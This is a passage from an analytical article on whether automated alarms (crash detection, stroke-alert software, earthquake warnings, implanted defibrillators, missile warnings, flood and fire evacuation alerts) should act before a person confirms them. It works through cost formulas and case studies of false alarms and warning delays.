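Even if 95% of unanswered alerts are false, having the phone call 911 is better than having it do nothing whenever missing a crash is more than 19 times as bad as making a false call, before counting any delay. Missing a crash is surely that bad when the driver is lying unconscious in a ditch. But false calls burden dispatchers and other people calling 911, and the burden grows if the calls arrive in bursts. A check by somebody else may be a better alternative to doing nothing. Chiaramonte describes crash services in which a trained operator examines the data and tries to speak to the people in the car before contacting 911. The check delays help for real crashes, but it spares the public call centre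 most of the work.

### Stroke alerts: starting before the scan is read

When a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries, doctors can often pull it out through a tube inserted at the groin, a procedure called thrombectomy. It works better the sooner it starts, but first somebody has to recognise the blockage on a scan and assemble a team. Software can shorten this stage by analysing the scan and alerting the stroke team before anyone has checked its finding. The team can then view the images and message each other on their phones. Doctors still decide whether to treat the patient, so a false alert can't lead to a thrombectomy without their approval.

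Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested this at four Houston-area hospitals. The hospitals switched on the alerts at different times, in a mostly random order, and the trial compared patients who had thrombectomies before and after the switch, 243 in all. Processing took less than five minutes on average, and the alert often arrived before the images appeared on the hospital's viewing system. The time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11.2 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 18 minutes. Most of the reduction came after the scan began, when an early alert could help.

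The trial found no clear difference in disability after 90 days, but it was too small to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Deaths fell from 44 of 140 patients to 13 of 103. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues couldn't explain this drop, which seems too large for 11 minutes to account for. In April 2026 the review *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)* still described the lack of proven functional benefit as the field's central unresolved problem.

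The early alert's effect is also hard to isolate because the hospitals got a shared messaging system at the same time, and staff knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded. *Workflow Improvements From Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Algorithms* (Ebirim, Le and Samaha, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found that each additional comment per patient in the app was associated with a further saving of 2.6 minutes. The number of users made no detectable difference. With only four hospitals, the association with comments may reflect other differences between them, but it fits the idea that an alert saves time only if people start work when they get it.

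*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026), a study in Catalonia, supports the same conclusion. It looked at 265 patients whom two smaller hospitals transferred to a stroke centre before or after software began sending its predictions to the remote neurologist. The time from arrival to the transfer request barely changed. The neurologist was already involved by phone and video and still had to make the decision, so an earlier prediction may have saved little waiting. The time from arrival to treatment fell by about 31 minutes, but over the same period the smaller hospitals began doing many more of the detailed scans themselves, so fewer patients needed another scan after transfer.

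The Houston trial included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so it couldn't count false alerts. Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues counted them for the same product in a hospital network based in Charlotte, North Carolina (*Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, 2022). Among 3,851 patients in 2021, the software produced 172 true alerts and 109 false ones, so *p* was 61%. The false alerts came to about two a week across the network. The software also missed 48 blockages, so doctors still have to read every scan, even when there is no alert.

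### When acting before checking is cheaper

The cost comparison needs one new quantity, *F*(*t*), which is the harm that a false action has already done when the cancellation arrives *t* minutes later. If a reviewer answers after the same time under both rules, the costs are:

| Alarm and reviewer's decision | Probability | Cost of confirming first | Cost of acting, then checking |
|---|---|---|---|
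| True, approved | *ps* | *D*(*t*) | 0 |
| True, dismissed | *p*(1 − *s*) | *L* | *L* |
| False, approved | (1 − *p*)*f* | *F* | *F* |
| False, dismissed | (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) | 0 | *F*(*t*) |

The two middle rows are the same under both rules, and so is the cost of the review. Acting before checking is therefore cheaper when

$$p\,s\,D(t) > (1-p)(1-f)\,F(t)$$

The left side is the harm from delaying the response to real events. The right side is the harm from false actions that somebody later cancels. In the earlier worked example, *p* = 0.1, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.1. Suppose the harm from the delay is *D*(*t*) = 2, and a false action has done a fifth of its full harm by the time it is cancelled, so *F*(*t*) = 0.2. The left side is then 0.19 and the right side is 0.162, so the system should act first, even though nine alarms in ten are false.

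The loss from a missed event, *L*, has dropped out. However terrible a missed event is, it doesn't favour acting first in this comparison, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a real alarm stops the response under either rule. (This assumes that a cancelled response achieves nothing. If fire crews have already rescued someone before the recall, acting first looks better than the formula suggests.)

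Acting first is easier to justify when the action is reversible, because *F*(*t*) stays small. If the harm from delay is again 2, acting first is better only if *F*(*t*) is below about 0.23, so cancelling must prevent more than three-quarters of the harm. Blocking a bank card can meet that standard if the bank unblocks it within minutes. An evacuation may not, because much of the disruption and any injuries on the stairs happen in the first few minutes.

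For the stroke alerts, with *p* at 61% and the same invented reviewer, acting first is better if the delay harms a patient whose alert is correct more than about 0.6 times as much as a false alert harms the team. A false alert distracts the team for a few minutes, which is clearly less harmful than the delay. For Seattle's burglar alarms, with *p* at 4%, acting first is better only if the delay does more than about 23 times as much harm as a dispatch that is later cancelled.

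Seattle's fees show how that harm can rise in steps. The city charges nothing if the alarm company cancels before police set out. City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring* lists a $30 fee for cancelling while officers are on their way, and the false-alarm fee applies once they arrive. False alarms therefore waste little police time if the check usually finishes before officers set out, but a check that takes slightly longer than the drive saves them none of the trip.

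A check after the action also has to be worth having at all. Compared with acting and never checking, it pays only when

$$(1-p)(1-f)\,[F-F(t)] > p(1-s)L + r$$

In the worked example, this requires *F*(*t*) to be below about 0.37. If a false action does most of its harm immediately, a later review can prevent little of it, but can still mistakenly cancel the response to a real event. The operator should then choose between confirming first and acting without a routine check.

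### What silence should mean

Any rule that waits for a person needs a timeout rule, which sets what happens if nobody answers. Let *q* be the share of unanswered alarms that are true, and *T* the time allowed. Acting on silence is better than doing nothing when

$$q\,[L-D(T)] > (1-q)F$$

The share *q* can differ greatly from *p*, because real events may change who is able to answer. If *u* is the chance that a true alarm goes unanswered and *v* the chance that a false one does, then

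$$q = \frac{pu}{pu + (1-p)v}$$

Suppose one crash alert in ten is real, half of the people in real crashes can't respond, and only 5% of uninjured people fail to dismiss the alert. If no one responds, the chance that the crash is real rises from 10% to about 53%. But if half of the uninjured people also miss the alert, perhaps because the phone is deep inside a ski jacket, the chance stays at 10% when no one responds. A countdown that works well for drivers can therefore work badly for skiers.

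When a distant reviewer doesn't respond, the reason usually has more to do with the reviewer than with the event. A monitoring operator may be busy, asleep or cut off by a network fault, and *q* is then roughly equal to *p*. If a missed event is 100 times as bad as a false action, the system should still act without a response when more than about 1% of alarms are true and the wait has done little harm. In a fire, an empty control room is another reason to sound the alarm, because no operator is there to protect the people in the building. But if a false action could be catastrophic, or the alarm is almost certainly false, the system should not act without a response and should pass the alarm to another reviewer.

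A longer countdown lets more people cancel false alarms but makes everyone who can't answer wait longer for help. In an earlier version of Apple's instructions, users had 20 seconds before the call, in two ten-second stages. They now have 40. In the worked example, suppose the extra 20 seconds lets people cancel another 10% of false alarms, which prevents 0.09 units of harm per alarm. If harm in a real event grows steadily to 100 over an hour, the extra wait adds at most about 0.056 units per alarm, so the longer countdown is worthwhile. It wouldn't be if people canceled only another 5% of false alarms. An operator can estimate the benefit from a log of when people cancel, but needs evidence about the emergency itself to estimate the harm from waiting.

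The countdown can differ between alarms. Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*, propose a phone app, still hypothetical, that would let patients with implanted defibrillators hold off treatment. They suggest shorter waits for faster heart rhythms, which are more likely to make a patient collapse. After a cancellation, the app would keep checking on the patient, for instance every ten seconds for the first minute, every minute for the next nine, and every five minutes for the following hour. These repeated checks are useful because someone who was well enough to cancel once may be unconscious a minute later. Above a set heart rate, the device could treat the patient even if they pressed the button.

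Noordman and colleagues also point out that an alert could distract a patient who is driving, and that a bystander could press the button when the patient needs treatment. Anyone designing a system that acts unless someone responds therefore has to decide who may stop it, and make it hard for other people to do so.

### Splitting the response into stages

Since each action needs its own calculation, a system can take a small, reversible step immediately, such as alerting a small team, while the public message waits for confirmation. The stroke software similarly alerts the team early and leaves treatment to doctors.

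Suppose that in the worked example, alerting a small team early removes three-quarters of the delay cost of 2, because people and equipment are already in place when the reviewer approves the full response. Suppose also that each false alert to the team costs 0.05. Confirming the whole response first costs 0.79 per alarm, and acting in full before checking costs about 0.76. Alerting the team at once and holding back the rest costs the least, about 0.69. This advantage disappears if the team can't prepare anything useful after the early alert, and it shrinks if the team gets so many false alerts that it stops preparing.

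Fire codes allow such a split. In what NFPA 72 calls a presignal system, the first signal goes immediately and only to a constantly staffed place, such as a control room or fire station. Rietz says airports and large convention centres might use one, since a false evacuation there would affect many people and help is close by. Hospitals often divide the alarm by area. A patient on an operating table can't leave when an alarm sounds, but the staff need to know about it. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *An overview of fire alarm notification strategies* describes alarms aimed only at staff in emergency departments and operating rooms, with public alarms in cafeterias and waiting areas.

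A system can also use the evidence for an alarm to decide whether to act before or after confirmation. Chiaramonte describes AVS-01, an alarm-industry standard that gives each alarm a level based on evidence such as video, audio or sensor data. A call centre could hold a low-level alarm for checking but send officers immediately if video shows an intruder.

Stages that run one after another can also add up to a long wait. Rietz notes that approved presignal systems normally can't add the code's other permitted delays, to stop them accumulating. But when a presignal system relies on a person to sound the general alarm, the code doesn't limit how long that person may take. An operator who copies this arrangement should add a deadline after which the general alarm sounds without approval.

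## Using more sensor evidence when time is short

A system can often filter out false alarms without asking a person, either by taking more readings from the same sensor or by holding the alarm until another sensor detects the same event. These checks are usually faster than a human one, and may be the only checks possible when there are only seconds to respond. They still delay the alarm, and they can lead the system to dismiss a real event.

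### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) addresses how long to keep collecting evidence. A sequential test has no preset number of readings. After each reading, the system calculates how many times more likely all the readings so far would be in a real event than in a harmless one. The system raises the alarm if this likelihood ratio reaches an upper bound, dismisses the event if it falls to a lower bound, and otherwise takes another reading.

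The bounds depend on which errors the operator will accept. For a false-alarm rate *α* and a miss rate *β*, Wald's approximate bounds are

$$\text{upper} = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose a sensor gives a "danger" reading 80% of the time in a real event and 20% of the time otherwise. Each "danger" reading then multiplies the ratio by four, and each "safe" reading divides it by four. If the bounds are symmetrical, the system stops once one kind of reading leads the other by a set number:

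| Lead needed to stop | Wrong decisions | Average number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.3 |

Widening the bounds by one reading cuts errors by about three quarters and adds fewer than two readings on average. A majority vote would need a fixed 15 readings to reduce the error rate to about 0.4%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer readings on average.

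An individual test can still run long when the readings are mixed. With a required lead of four, about one test in ten is undecided after ten readings. A sequential test with a deadline therefore needs a timeout rule, just as a human check does.

Rare events need a higher upper bound. If only 1 check in 100,000 involves a real event, an alarm from this sensor is still probably false when "danger" readings lead by eight. At a lead of nine, the chance that it is true rises to about 72%. The lower bound can stay close to the starting point, so most harmless checks end after a few readings, but the closer it is, the more real events the system dismisses.

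The same method can work over years instead of seconds. The encyclopedia article *Sequential probability ratio test* describes research by Spiegelhalter and colleagues on monitoring doctors' results. They showed that a sequential test could have helped identify the British doctor Harold Shipman as a murderer much earlier.

### Sensors that fail together

The figures in the table assume that errors in different readings are independent. The earlier example of a rare-event detector shows how much the results depend on this assumption. Only about 1% of that detector's alarms are true. Suppose the operator adds an identical detector and acts only when both fire. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm once in a million harmless checks, compared with once in a thousand for one detector. The share of alarms that are true rises to about 91%, and the pair still catches 98% of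 events.

If a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from a fault that sets off both, such as a power failure or a damaged cable, both will give a false alarm at once in about one of every 10,000 harmless checks. Only about 9% of the alarms given by both will be real. A shared cause behind a small fraction of the errors removes most of the benefit of the second detector.

Repeated readings from one sensor are especially vulnerable, because if the sensor sticks on "danger", the likelihood ratio will climb to the upper bound as fast as possible. An operator should usually choose a second sensor on a different cable over a third on the same cable.

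### Earthquake warnings: seconds

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, alerts the public without human approval. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves, followed by slower ones that do most of the damage. The system is designed to detect the fast waves and warn people before the slower ones arrive.

*ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes software that needs fast-wave readings from at least four stations to estimate an earthquake's location and size. Where stations are dense, the first alert usually goes out about four to six seconds after the earthquake starts, and many people receive it within another half-second to five seconds. They then need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the floor, take cover and hold on.

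Fewer sensors can give similar accuracy if each has longer to record. *Generalized Neural Networks for Real-Time Earthquake Early Warning* (2023) tested an experimental detector on 130 relatively large earthquakes. With dense stations, the first alarm came about four seconds after the first station picked up the earthquake. With three to five stations, the alarm could take more than eight seconds, but the errors in the estimates were similar.

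Requiring fewer sensors to agree saves time. MyShake, a phone app, uses the motion sensors in people's phones to detect earthquakes. *Towards Global Earthquake Early Warning with the MyShake Smartphone Seismic Network* (2019) describes changing the detection settings for an earthquake that phones in Berkeley had recorded. The original settings required at least six phones in a square 10 kilometres across. Reducing this to two phones in a square one kilometre across brought the first alert forward to 5.7 seconds after the earthquake began, early enough to give central San Francisco 0.7 seconds of warning and San Jose 13.3 seconds. But the looser settings also raise the risk of a false alarm, because a passing train is much more likely to shake two phones on the same street than six spread across a city.

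ShakeAlert also varies the wait by distance. Its early magnitude estimates tend to be too high, so for the first five seconds it limits alerts to places within 100 kilometres of the earthquake. Damaging waves take nearly half a minute to travel that far, so distant users lose little by waiting. When an earthquake struck near Prattville, California, in May 2023, the first magnitude estimate was 6.4, but five seconds later it was 5.5. McGuire and colleagues credit the wait with preventing an unnecessary alert in Sacramento.

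ShakeAlert's testers track two measures so that programmers can't improve warning times simply by alerting everyone. The first is the share of strongly shaken places that would get at least ten seconds' warning. The second is roughly the share of wireless alerts that arrive before noticeable shaking. Alerting a huge area would raise the first share but lower the second.

### The false alert of 4 December 2025

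Just after 8am local time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude-5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that hadn't happened. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025) shows that the alert used five stations and predicted about seven seconds of warning for Carson City and 12 for Reno. KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* reports that phones buzzed in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away. The five-second pause couldn't have prevented this, because it relies on later data to correct the estimate, and here the estimate stayed at 5.9 from the first message to the last.

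USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. Three of the five stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data-processing centres malfunctioned. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. The four-station minimum would have stopped the alert if each of these three problems had affected only one station, but the communications problem affected three, which brought the total to five.

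The communications fault may have begun at a single station. The New York Times' *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025) reports preliminary findings by the head of Nevada's seismological laboratory that a faulty power system at one station played a role. A ShakeAlert scientist said this station had caused the transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data.

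After the alert, operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations. Five members of Congress from California asked USGS whether it was considering additional checks (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). In its January 2026 statement, the agency said it was working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, while keeping detection extremely fast.

The system could count stations that share a communications link as a single station. That would have stopped this alert, but it would delay warnings of real earthquakes where stations are sparse. In December 2024, a magnitude-5.7 earthquake struck 63 kilometres east of Carson City. According to USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2024), the first message went out 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began. By then, the damaging waves had probably covered most of the distance to the city, so waiting for another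 station could have left the city with no warning.

ShakeAlert already has some sensors with separate data links. About 950 satellite-positioning stations measure how far the ground has moved, and in a 2019 earthquake at Ridgecrest, California, their data arrived normally while the seismic data was late. But the software uses their magnitude estimate only when it is at least 7.0 and the seismic estimate has already reached 6.0. The positioning data can therefore correct the estimated size of a great earthquake, but it could not help determine whether a magnitude-5.9 earthquake was real.

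Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) reports that about 30% of the state's stations need maintenance each month, ranging from software updates to replacing severed cables. Faults will keep occurring in a network this large, so the design has to cope with broken stations, including several broken in the same way.

The false alert is a weak argument for adding a human approver. In Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), a USGS scientist says that staff on watch around the clock checked the data after the alert went out and determined that it was false. In a real earthquake of that size, shaking would probably have reached most people before the staff finished. The Washington Times (2025) reports that this was the first false alarm from a system that had sent more than 170 alerts since 2019. If approval always came too late,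 it would have prevented one false alert but blocked about 170 real warnings. Approval would then be worthwhile only if a false alert did about 170 times as much harm as an average real warning prevents. Most of those warnings probably prevented very little harm, because large earthquakes are rare, but alerts would also have to wait for approval in a large earthquake, which is what California built the system for.

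### Implanted defibrillators: up to a minute

An implanted defibrillator can take longer to collect evidence. It detects dangerously fast rhythms from the heart's lower chambers and treats them with rapid pacing pulses or a shock. Because it relies mainly on heart rate, it sometimes treats a fast but less dangerous rhythm from the upper chambers, or electrical noise from a broken lead. The patient has no cancel button like the one on a wearable defibrillator, so the device's settings have to prevent these mistakes.

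The MADIT-RIT trial randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) describes the settings used in each group. The results below are hazard ratios, which divide the rate of an event in one group by the rate in the conventional group.

| Group | Patients | Heart rate (beats a minute) and wait before treatment | First inappropriate treatment | Death from any cause |
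|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | 170–199: 2.5 seconds; 200 or more: 1 second | 1 | 1 |
| High-rate | 500 | 200 or more: 2.5 seconds | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Delayed | 486 | 170–199: 60 seconds; 200–249: 12 seconds; 250 or more: 2.5 seconds | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Both alternatives cut inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters. The evidence for fewer deaths is stronger in the high-rate group than in the delayed group. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio for death was 0.24 to 0.85 in the high-rate group, so a reduction is likely. It was 0.30 to 1.02 in the delayed group, which is consistent with a large benefit or none.

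The 55% reduction in deaths therefore occurred in the group for which doctors mainly raised the detection threshold, though those devices also waited 1.5 seconds longer at very high rates. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) obscures this by giving the 0.45 figure for both approaches together, whereas De Sensi and colleagues attribute it to high-rate programming alone. The trial supports waiting as a way to avoid wrong treatments, but it doesn't establish that waiting saved lives. The two results are also too close to show that a higher threshold works better than a longer wait.

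Waiting also reduced treatment of rhythms that the device had correctly identified as coming from the lower chambers. De Sensi and colleagues describe a later analysis of the trial in which many of these rhythms stopped by themselves during the longer wait. The device still treated those that persisted, and fainting and deaths did not increase. For a patient whose rhythm was about to stop anyway, waiting is beneficial because it avoids an unnecessary and possibly painful treatment. Waiting has no such benefit for an earthquake warning, since the shaking arrives either way.

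Nobody has fully explained the fall in deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) raises the possibility that pacing pulses, as well as shocks, do harm, but calls the results hypothesis-generating. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, also say the cause has not been fully evaluated. Fleeman and Aleong note that sicker patients may simply get more shocks. In one study, patients shocked because of an upper-chamber rhythm had a higher risk of death, but those shocked because of a broken lead did not. This casts doubt on studies that only compare shocked patients with others, but less doubt on MADIT-RIT, where random assignment should have spread the sicker patients across the groups.

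A few seconds of extra evidence can help. In another randomised trial, ADVANCE III, one group's devices identified a dangerous rhythm after 18 fast beats out of 24, and the other group's after 30 out of 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 beats take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds. De Sensi and colleagues report that the longer count reduced treatments by 37%, and Fleeman and Aleong report no increase in fainting.

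Many devices also compare the electrical shape of each heartbeat with a stored sample of the patient's normal rhythm, because rhythms from the upper chambers usually keep that shape. One manufacturer's devices hold off treatment if at least three of the last eight beats match. Making a match easier prevents more inappropriate treatments but makes the device more likely to withhold treatment the patient needs.

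In *AHA*, Stuart quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating, while accepting "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias". The delayed group's settings limited that risk by shortening the wait as the heart rate rose. A patient with a heart rate of 180 could wait a minute, but one with a rate of 250, who might collapse within seconds, got treatment almost at once.

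### Missile warnings: minutes

A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine much less, so officers had only minutes to investigate a warning. People often cite three false alarms from 1979 to 1983 as evidence that a human should make the final judgement.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that watches for attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed it too. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers took about six minutes to contact the sites that ran the early-warning satellites and radars and learn that none had detected a launch. In that time, fighter aircraft and the president's emergency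 command plane took off, though the president was not on board.

On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The command's duty officers checked with NORAD, whose staff found no launches in the sensor data, and within minutes they concluded that the warning was false. Screens at different command posts also showed conflicting information. A failed computer chip had been putting false missile counts into messages between the centres. The fault recurred three days later.

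In both American cases, the satellites and radars worked properly, and the error arose in the computers and communications that carried the warnings. The officers found the error by going back to the sensors, since studying the screens more carefully would only have shown them the same attack again. Much of the credit therefore belongs to the independent sensor data, which software could also have compared with the screens. The officers contributed by doubting the screens, knowing whom to ask, and taking only reversible steps in the meantime.

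Stanislav Petrov had much less evidence on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles to his centre near Moscow. Specialists who studied the satellite images couldn't see a missile, but the light made the images hard to read. Ground radars couldn't detect any missiles until they rose above the horizon, several minutes later. After about five minutes, Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, because the system had reported so few missiles and he distrusted it as new. The radars later detected nothing, but Petrov said afterwards that he hadn't been certain when he made the decision.

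These cases can't show that human judgement is reliable, because all three alarms were false. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have had the same perfect record. The cases therefore provide no evidence about *s*, the chance that a reviewer approves a true alarm.

These three cases are also weak evidence about how often people approve false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly approved 60% of false alarms would still reject three in a row about 6% of the time. The cases are also famous partly because they ended well. If an officer had wrongly confirmed an attack and a nuclear war had followed, there might be no survivors to record it.

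The record of human judgement is much longer than three cases. American officers held thousands of routine conferences about doubtful warning data in those years, and no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch. This is real evidence that disastrous approvals are not frequent, but it reflects a whole chain of sensors, procedures and commanders rather than one reviewer's judgement. It also includes no true alarms. People can cause false alarms too, as an employee in Hawaii did in 2018 by sending the public a false missile alert.

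Petrov disbelieved the warning mainly because he expected a real attack to be massive. In 1979, the American screens did show a massive attack, so the same reasoning would have made that false alarm more convincing. Checking the satellites and radars worked regardless of how many missiles the screens showed.

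## Deciding who may approve a public warning

Floods and wildfires usually give more notice than earthquakes, and in most places an official has to approve an evacuation message before it goes out. People often blame that approval for late warnings. Hearings, official reviews and court testimony from three recent disasters point to approval as the main cause of delay in only one, Valencia, where the officials involved still dispute what happened.

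### How a warning reaches phones

An American county can warn people by phone in two main ways. The federal Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, or IPAWS, reaches every mobile phone in a chosen area, while commercial services such as CodeRED reach only people who have signed up. The National Weather Service can also send flood warnings through IPAWS, but NBC News' *FEMA records show Kerr County didn't alert all cellphones as flooding began* explains that Weather Service forecasters can't tell people to evacuate. The county or city makes that decision, so forecasters who see a flood coming depend on a local official, who may be asleep, to order an evacuation. Spain has a similar system, ES-Alert, and in Valencia the regional government decides when to use it.

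Each person who must approve a warning or pass it on adds time. Insurance Journal (2025) describes how evacuation orders were issued in Los Angeles County during the Palisades Fire. The fire and sheriff's departments chose the areas to evacuate and told a member of the county's emergency office at the command post. That person phoned or texted a colleague at the emergency operations centre, who entered the order in the alerting software. Associated Press (2025) reports that the process took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with 30 to 60 under the county's previous system.

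Each extra person who must approve a warning makes it more likely that someone can't be reached. Suppose three officials each have an 80% chance of answering the phone at night. If all three must agree, the warning can go out only 51% of the time. If any one of them may approve it, it can go out 99% of the time. Both figures assume that the officials' absences are unrelated, which may not be true on a holiday weekend.

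### Kerr County, Texas, July 2025

Before dawn on 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County and killed 119 people. At 4.22am a volunteer fire chief asked the sheriff's office to send a CodeRED alert to residents of Hunt, a community on the river. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. According to a timeline the sheriff, Larry Leitha, later gave legislators, a sergeant approved the request at 4.23am and the alert went out 38 minutes later, at 5.01am (Ligon, *Kerr County officials give timeline of emergency response to flooding*). Early news reports blamed the delay on the need for approval, which by this account took one minute.

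Leitha said the dispatchers were overwhelmed, according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025). The two people on duty handled 19 calls and 168 radio messages between 4.22am and 5.01am, or nearly five a minute.

Other records give different times for the alert. The Texas Tribune obtained records of an alert at 4.40am that reached 1,113 people, while KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, found no record of an alert before 5.34am. Sending could therefore have taken anywhere from 17 to 71 minutes. In every version, sending took far longer than approval, although the approval time comes only from the sheriff's office.

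The county lost much more time before anyone asked for an alert. The weather service had sent a flood warning to phones at 1.14am. An innkeeper called at about 2.52am to report "a big flood coming", and by 3.30am a family was on a roof asking for rescue. The first call from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, came at 3.57am. The river was sweeping campers away at around that time, according to a lawyer for the family that owned the camp, so even an instant alert at 4.22am would have been too late for them.

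A staffing problem caused part of this earlier delay. The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the county judge, who headed emergency management, was asleep at a house near Austin. The emergency coordinator was at home sick, and the sheriff was asleep until a deputy contacted him at about 4.20am. Nobody had appointed a backup for the coordinator.

Officials also lacked information. No river gauge was working near Camp Mystic, and the coordinator told legislators that the data had given "no clear indicator that a catastrophic flood was imminent". The county's own warning reached only CodeRED subscribers because the county sent nothing through IPAWS that day, although it was authorised to use it.

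### Western Altadena, January 2025

The Eaton Fire started at 6.18pm on 7 January 2025 in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles. The county ordered people out of the town's eastern side that evening, but it didn't order an evacuation west of Lake Avenue until 3.25am. All but one of the fire's 19 deaths occurred west of that road, according to LAist.

According to extracts Los Angeles County has published from a review by the consultancy McChrystal Group, firefighters radioed at 2.18am that the fire appeared to be moving west. Commanders began assessing more areas and took about 42 minutes to decide, telling the emergency office at about 3am to send new orders. Passing on and sending those orders took about another 25 minutes.

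Inexperience may have accounted for some of those 25 minutes. Only four employees were trained on the county's new alerting software, and Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?* reports that the people sending alerts that night had never used it in an emergency. But 25 minutes was normal for the county's process, so the number of handovers probably mattered more.

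Before 2.18am the main problem was missing information. High winds had grounded all aircraft since 6.45pm, so commanders couldn't follow the fire from above. Between 1.12am and 3am they gave no evacuation instructions for this fire, because they believed every threatened area already had a warning or an order. Yet a building west of Lake Avenue was burning by 12.55am, two and a half hours before the evacuation order.

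Citygate Associates, a consultancy hired by the fire department, found that commanders had not delayed the 3.25am evacuation order. According to Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue at about 5.13am, nearly two hours after the order. But the front is a poor measure of when people needed to leave, because separate spot fires reached the area earlier, and the order was late for anyone whose street was already burning at 1am.

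It is also unclear whether commanders ignored an earlier request. Firefighters recalled suggesting, in a phone call shortly before midnight, that evacuation orders should cover the foothills as far west as La Cañada. Commanders didn't recall this. A May 2026 amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) discusses text messages sent just after the call, which took place at 11.23pm. The texts named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders, and the fire department places those zones in Sierra Madre, a different town. This weakens the firefighters' account, but the texts don't record what anyone said during the call. If the firefighters are right, commanders took more than three and a half hours to act on the request.

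Two reviews for the state are less favourable to the county than Citygate's. An analysis reported in December 2025, before Citygate's, found that the fire was heading for western Altadena earlier than officials had said (Fire Safety Research Institute's *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025)). A state audit released in December 2026 cited late evacuation alerts in the Eaton and Palisades fires, and failures in communication and planning (MyNewsLA's *Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026)).

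### Valencia, October 2024

Floods killed 230 people in the Spanish province of Valencia on 29 October 2024. The regional government sent its ES-Alert message at 8.11pm, and by then most of the victims had died, according to Ara, a Catalan newspaper. Much of what is known about the delay comes from testimony to an investigating judge. Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister responsible for emergencies, is under criminal investigation, and other witnesses also have reasons to defend their conduct.

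Officials had some warning. The state weather agency phoned the regional emergency service at 7.31am about a red warning for the province's southern coast, according to a chronology from Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024). TodoAlicante's *Judge Receives Remaining Videos from Cecopi* (2025) describes a video from before 2pm in which the region's head of emergencies says the Poyo ravine worries her most. The emergency committee didn't meet until 5pm.

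Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, testified that he proposed an ES-Alert at 5.15pm and again at 5.38pm, but that Salomé Pradas and the provincial fire chief stopped it. Ara's *A senior Emergency Services official claims that Salomé Pradas* (2025) reports both his account and Pradas's denial. Suárez said he had a draft by 5.45pm. According to Rallo's *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas* (2025), doubts about the wording, a video call with mayors, and corrections to words and accents in Spanish and Valencian then delayed it. A technician testified that Pradas had told staff to send nothing until she authorised it (Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*).

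Pradas denies that her requests delayed the message and says that officials didn't discuss the text before 7pm. Even by her account, officials took more than an hour to discuss and send a short text. The judge in the criminal case has upheld an order for a handwriting test on the draft.

The technician also testified that the regional government wasn't monitoring water levels in the ravines, so missing information may have caused some of the delay. But if Suárez's account is right, a senior official thought the evidence justified an alert almost three hours before it went out, and most of that time went to getting permission and settling the wording.

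### The harm from false warnings

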